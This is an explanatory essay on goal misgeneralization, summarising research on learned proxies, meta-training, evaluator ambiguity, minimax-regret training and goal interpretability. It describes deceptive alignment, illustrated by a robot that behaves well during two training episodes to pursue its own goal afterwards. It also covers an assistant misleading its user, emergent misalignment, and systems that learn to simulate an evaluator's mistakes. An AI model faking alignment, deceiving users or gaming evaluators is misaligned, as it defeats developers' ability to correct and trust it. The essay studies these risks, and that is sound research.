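*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) analyses trained systems that search for plans that score well on an internal objective. In one example, an agent learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. Its internal objective could be reaching doors or reaching red things, and only a maze with blue doors would show which.

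If training is long and varied enough, they expect such a system to take in the training objective in some form. It could internalize the objective, so that the goal in its weights matches the training objective. Or it could model the objective from what it observes, while its own goal "points to" that model. A pointing system pursues whatever the objective turns out to be, so it changes course when its information changes.

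A system can know what someone wants and still pursue something else. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant that learned to schedule Alice's social life before the pandemic, when she always met her friends in restaurants. It might know that she now prefers video calls but book restaurants anyway, and even mislead her about the risk of infection.

The agent in the mazes resembles a pointing system because it gets the goal of each episode from its inputs. But the pointer is fixed in its weights after training. New evidence can change which door the agent identifies as the goal, but not whether it tracks what the partner wants or where the partner stops.

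According to Hubinger and colleagues, one reason training might favour pointing is that a pointing system can look up part of the objective in its surroundings. It then has less to store, and training may favour solutions with shorter descriptions. They also note an obstacle: a system needs a model of the objective before its goal can point to it. Meta-training largely removes this obstacle, because an agent earns little reward until it can work out the goal of the episode. This is probably the best theoretical reason to expect meta-training to help.

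A preference for short descriptions can also favour the wrong pointer. "Go where the partner stops" is probably simpler than any rule that involves the partner's wishes. To rule out the simpler alternatives, training has to include situations in which each of them fails. An objective that takes 10 bits to describe has about 1,000 shorter alternatives, and one that takes 20 bits has about a million. Most of these are nonsense and fail immediately, but Hubinger's group expect ruling out the alternatives to become exponentially harder as the intended objective becomes more complex.

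They also describe a case they call deceptive alignment, in which a system models the training objective but keeps a different goal, and behaves well only so that training won't change that goal. Suppose a robot wants to reach corner B, training rewards corner A, and there are two training episodes followed by three without training. If it goes to B in the first episode, training will correct it and it will reach B only once. If it goes to A in both training episodes, it can reach B in the other three.

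Such a system must have a goal that extends beyond the next weight update, know that training selects it for some objective, and expect that selection to end. A small agent in a grid world almost certainly meets none of these conditions. A language model that reads about how developers train AI could meet some of them, and training it to infer hidden objectives would also train a skill that deception requires.

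### Why moving the problem may still help

Defenders of meta-training can accept all this and still prefer a fallible rule to a stored goal. Correcting a stored goal requires retraining the agent, whereas an agent that infers its goal can correct itself from new evidence. In the room with objects A and B, three mistaken steps towards A gave odds of 64 to 1 in favour of A. If the person then takes seven steps towards B, the odds become 256 to 1 in favour of B. AssistanceZero did something similar when it removed blocks from a wall after a person had broken one.

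Such evidence can fix a wrong belief about which goal applies, but not a wrong link between goals and signals, because the agent uses that same link to interpret the correction. In the maze, a person who sees the wrong door open may hurry over to close it. The agent takes the person's stopping at that door as a sign that they want it open, so it opens the door again.

Defenders can also argue that one general rule is easier to check than many separate goals. If developers trained 1,000 agents on 1,000 goals, each agent could have its own proxy, so the developers would have to test every agent. If they trained a single agent that uses one rule for every goal, they would only have to test it on a sample of goals. If it succeeds at 300 randomly chosen new goals in a row, they can be about 95% confident that it fails at no more than 1% of goals of that kind.

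The weak point is the phrase "of that kind". If the sample comes from the program that generated the training tasks, with the same scripted partner, it will contain no shoelaces. A faulty rule also does wider damage, because it affects every goal the agent infers with it.

### Rules that language models pick up from examples

Language models often pick up a rule from examples in their prompt, so they show how such rules go wrong. The Gopher test by Shah and colleagues, which ended with the question "What's 6?", is a small case. Each of the ten example dialogues involved two unknowns, which fits at least three rules:

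- Ask exactly two questions, then answer.
- Ask about each unknown, then answer.
- Ask at least one question, then answer.

The researchers tested Gopher on 100 randomly generated prompts for each number of unknowns from zero to three. Gopher succeeded with one and three unknowns, which rules out the first rule, and its unnecessary question is consistent only with the third. After the user replied that 6 is 6, Gopher correctly answered that 6 + 2 is 8, so it could do the sum.

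The prompt began by describing a computer that gives the value of an expression once it knows all the variables. That was enough information to avoid the mistake, but the examples had more influence than the description. One example without unknowns would probably have fixed this, but somebody would have had to think of including it.

Models newer than Gopher have made more serious mistakes of this type than asking a needless but harmless question. In 2025, researchers found that training a language model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect they called emergent misalignment. Later work produced the same effect by putting bad examples in the prompt, without changing the weights.

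In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) investigated what about such prompts causes the effect. They gave models eight answers that contained risky financial advice or dangerous advice about extreme sports, then asked 64 questions, many about other subjects. Some prompts presented the eight answers as demonstrations of how the assistant responds, and others presented the same text as documents to consult. A second model judged whether each new answer was misaligned, and people checked a sample of its judgements.

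With Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, misaligned answers were 30 percentage points more common after financial demonstrations than after financial documents. For sports, the difference was 31.6 points. On 35 questions unrelated to money, danger, medicine or crime, 28.6% of answers were misaligned after the financial demonstrations and 1.1% after the documents.

The next table shows the results when the prompt presented the financial advice in other ways, with or without a request to continue in the same style.

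| How the prompt presented the advice | Misaligned answers without the request | Misaligned answers with the request |
|---|---|---|
| As a log of an assistant's answers | 3.9% | 52.3% |
| As documents | 0% | 68.0% |

The model therefore became misaligned when the prompt presented harmful text as behaviour to continue, but the text alone had little effect. Grok 4.1 showed a smaller gap between demonstrations and documents, and several other leading models showed none.

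Eight pieces of reckless financial advice fit both the goal "give reckless financial advice" and the broader goal "give harmful answers". Someone who wanted reckless financial advice, perhaps for a character in a novel, probably wouldn't want harmful answers to philosophy questions. On nearly three in ten unrelated questions, Gemini behaved as if it had the broader goal. A robot that makes matcha for someone who wanted black tea makes the same kind of mistake, with milder consequences. The experiment doesn't show whether Gemini inferred a goal or only continued a pattern, but either way a few examples led to behaviour that the person who wrote them may not have intended.

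Language models also add goals that nobody has. *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (2026) tested whether models can detect what a user wants but hasn't said, using planning problems in which a goal is a list of conditions, such as which block stands on which. Qwen added incorrect conditions in 11% of its answers with one prompt and 41% with another. For Gemma, the rate varied from 17% to 33%. The wording of the prompt therefore greatly affected how often the models added conditions that weren't part of the goal.

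### When two goals earn the same reward

More accurate feedback would not determine which rule an agent learns. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves this for AI systems that answer questions. In one example, developers train a system to judge whether programs are correct, using a human engineer's verdicts, all of which are right. The system could learn to report whether a program is correct, or to predict what the engineer would say. Both rules earn full reward in training, but they give different answers when a program has an error too subtle for the engineer to notice.

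Friedl's group call a training environment ambiguous between two goals if the same behaviour is optimal for both in every training condition. If the two goals call for very different behaviour elsewhere, and the training method might return any agent that performs perfectly in training, then the method might return an agent that pursues the wrong goal. This follows almost directly from the definitions, since an agent with the wrong goal also performs perfectly in training.

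The same argument applies to evaluators. If an evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some in other conditions, training may produce a system that simulates the evaluator instead of answering honestly. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that follow a learnable pattern, every system that does as well as possible must simulate the evaluator. For example, if the engineer always approves programs that mishandle leap years, a system gets more reward by approving them too.

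The theorem about perfect evaluators doesn't establish how likely the bad outcome is. It assumes that training doesn't favour any of the agents that perform equally well. Real training does favour some, though these can be the ones that pursue the proxy, as in CoinRun. Friedl and colleagues also assume that the developers and the system describe the world with the same variables, and that the system is never mistaken about what it observes. The result about learnable mistakes covers only single decisions that don't change the facts in question. The theorems apply only to training methods that depend on the agent's behaviour alone, so a method that inspects the network's internal computations might do better.

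In most of the hidden-goal experiments, a program that knows the goal computes the reward, so the evaluator never makes mistakes. The ambiguity comes from the partner. If partners are always right during training, "do what the partner does" and "do what the partner wants" lead to the same optimal behaviour. DeepMind's agent was trained this way, and it then followed the anti-expert. The result about learnable mistakes applies more directly to systems such as InstructGPT, which are trained on people's judgements and so are rewarded for matching their mistakes too.

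### Training on the tasks where the agent loses most

One way to remove the ambiguity between an intended goal and a proxy is to include training tasks in which the two call for different behaviour. Abdel Sadek and colleagues showed that such tasks may have no effect if they are rare, and they propose a method that automatically makes them common. The method uses regret, the difference between the best possible score on a task and the agent's score. An adversary, a program that chooses the training tasks, tries to maximize the agent's regret, and the agent learns to minimize it. This objective is called minimax regret.

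Suppose a mouse earns 1 point for reaching cheese in a maze, and the cheese is in the top left corner in 99% of levels. A mouse that always runs to the corner scores about 0.99 on average, so it has little reason to change. Its regret is 0 when the cheese is in the corner and 1 when it isn't. An adversary would therefore choose only levels with the cheese elsewhere, and the mouse's average would fall to 0 and stay there until it learned to look for cheese.

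If training gets the agent's worst-case regret within ε of the lowest possible, the agent will provably score within ε of the best possible on any mix of levels, however much that mix differs from the original one. The guarantee covers only levels that the adversary could have chosen.

They compared this approach with domain randomization in three grid worlds. In two of them a mouse looks for cheese, which is usually in the corner in one world and on a dish in the other. In the third it collects keys and opens chests. Most training levels there have three keys and ten chests, so collecting every key is a good strategy. The test levels have ten keys and three chests, and a mouse that has learned to value keys wastes time collecting more than it can use. The share of training levels that distinguished the intended goal from the proxy ranged from one in 100,000 to one in ten.

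One adversary could only replay levels on which the agent had done badly, while another could also edit them to make similar ones. Each needed an estimate of the best possible score on a level, taken either from the best score seen so far on that level or from a program that solved it exactly.

With the cheese in the corner, domain randomization needed about 10% of levels to be distinguishing, while every version of the new method worked with 1%, and some with fewer. The adversary that could edit levels, combined with exact solutions, prevented goal misgeneralization in all three games at every share of distinguishing levels tested, even one in 100,000. It also worked with no distinguishing levels at the start, if its edits could create them.

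The method did worse when it had to estimate the best possible score from experience. In the game with keys and chests, the editing adversary with estimated scores did worse than domain randomization. The distinguishing levels have few chests, so agents rarely reach good scores on them by chance. If the best possible score is 3 but no run has scored more than 1, an agent that scores 1 appears to have no regret, so the adversary ignores the level.

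Abdel Sadek and colleagues also assume that the reward is correct in the unusual levels, where designers are most likely to make mistakes. The agents in their experiments had one fixed goal and no partner to interpret.

Minimax regret can also train an agent to ignore people when the goal is hidden. Suppose there are four doors, the agent may open only one, and an adversary chooses which door is right and where the partner stops. If the agent always opens the door where the partner stops, the adversary picks a misleading partner and the regret is 1. If the agent ignores the partner and guesses at random, it is right a quarter of the time whatever the adversary does, so the regret is 0.75, and no other strategy has a lower worst-case regret.

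The designers could prevent this by allowing only partners who are right at least 90% of the time. Following the partner would then give a regret of at most 0.1. But this limit is an assumption about how people's behaviour relates to their goals, and such assumptions are one way a proxy can enter.

### Which goals agents end up with

The theorems describe which goals an agent could have after training, but not which it is likely to have. Brown and Young (2026) studied this in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained 108 agents to reach coloured shapes, such as a red cross, in small mazes. The agents had different training histories, some with one target and others with two in succession. The researchers then put each agent in 276 kinds of new maze, each with a different pair of objects, and recorded which object it reached first in 100 attempts.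 Some objects had a colour or shape that none of the agents had encountered.

The agents chose fairly consistently between two unfamiliar objects, although training had not determined which they should choose. The researchers gave each object a score for each agent, so that a larger difference in scores meant a more reliable preference, much as in the formula with β. Scores fitted to some pairs correctly predicted the agent's more frequent choice in 89.73% of the other pairs.

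The preferences followed a few patterns:

- Shape usually mattered more than colour. Crosses attracted agents most strongly, and black was the weakest feature.
- Agents that trained on a second target kept some of their preference for features of the first.
- If both targets shared a feature, the preference for it grew stronger, and the agent learned less about what was new in the second target. Reversing the order of the targets could therefore change the final preferences a lot.

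Brown and Young could predict much of this from the training history. Their model represents an agent's preferences with a few numbers and simulates how training would change them. It also worked for types of training history they had not used to fit it. If a similar model worked for larger systems, developers could estimate, before training an agent, which proxy it was likely to learn.

None of these agents had to infer a goal from a partner, so applying the results to learned rules is speculative. But if an agent starts with reliable partners and its habit of following them persists as these early preferences did, adding mistaken partners later may not remove it.

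### Experiments that separate the rules

Many tests of goal inference use new goals but the same kind of partner, so they can't distinguish the intended rule from its proxies. In the maze with doors, experimenters could change one thing at a time to test each place where a proxy might enter.

| Where the proxy would enter | What changes | Agent that serves the partner's goal | Agent with a proxy |
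|---|---|---|---|
| Range of goals | The partner wants two doors open | Opens both, or waits for more evidence | Opens one and stops |
| Link between goal and signal | The partner pauses at other doors on the way | Waits to see where the partner goes next | Opens a door at the first pause |
| Learned rule | The kitchen moves while the partner is away, and only the agent sees it | Opens the new kitchen door | Opens the old kitchen door, where the partner stops |

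The test with the moved kitchen is the most informative because the partner's behaviour and goal point to different doors, and the agent has enough information to know this. Psychologists use similar tests to find out when children understand that other people can have false beliefs. In training, the agent would need to learn that partners want to reach particular rooms, but the rooms would never move.

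An agent could fail this test because it can't keep track of what the partner knows. To check, the experimenters could use the tuning test from Shah and colleagues' definition by giving the agent a few training episodes with moved rooms. If it quickly learned to open the right door, it probably already had the necessary skills and was using them for a different goal.

Another approach would be to read the rule from the network. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) presents GoalScope, a method that turns a language model's internal activity into a description of what it is trying to do. Given pairs of words such as "light" and "heavy", it produced the description "Identifying antonyms." The paper finds the relevant parts of the network using only programming tasks, then applies them to ordinary language. It also tries the method on a model with emergent misalignment, but that test consists of selected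 examples. A next step would be to train one model to copy its partners and another to help them, and check whether GoalScope can tell which is which.

The sceptics' argument is weakest when applied to the range of goals. Designers can easily widen the range with a program, an adversary can find rare combinations of goals that the agent handles badly, and a person can often see that the agent has stopped too early. The proxy still moves, but to a place where it is easier to find. Goals that the program can't generate remain a problem.

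The argument that the proxy has only been moved is strongest for the assumed link between people's goals and the signals they give. The agent interprets corrections through the same link, and training against an adversary with too much freedom teaches the agent to ignore people. Even complete records of what people do can't show which of their actions are mistakes. Experiments that assign people goals can make the link more accurate, but the agent still has to assume that people behave the same way when they pursue their own goals.

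Whether the learned rule itself contains a proxy depends on the agent's design. DeepMind's agent received reward only for its own actions, so its training did not distinguish copying the partner from working out the order of the spheres. AssistanceZero also had to predict the person's plan, and a rule such as "place a block wherever the person does" would do badly at that. The prediction requirement makes a proxy in the rule less likely and lets experimenters check what the network predicts when a person builds something other than a house.
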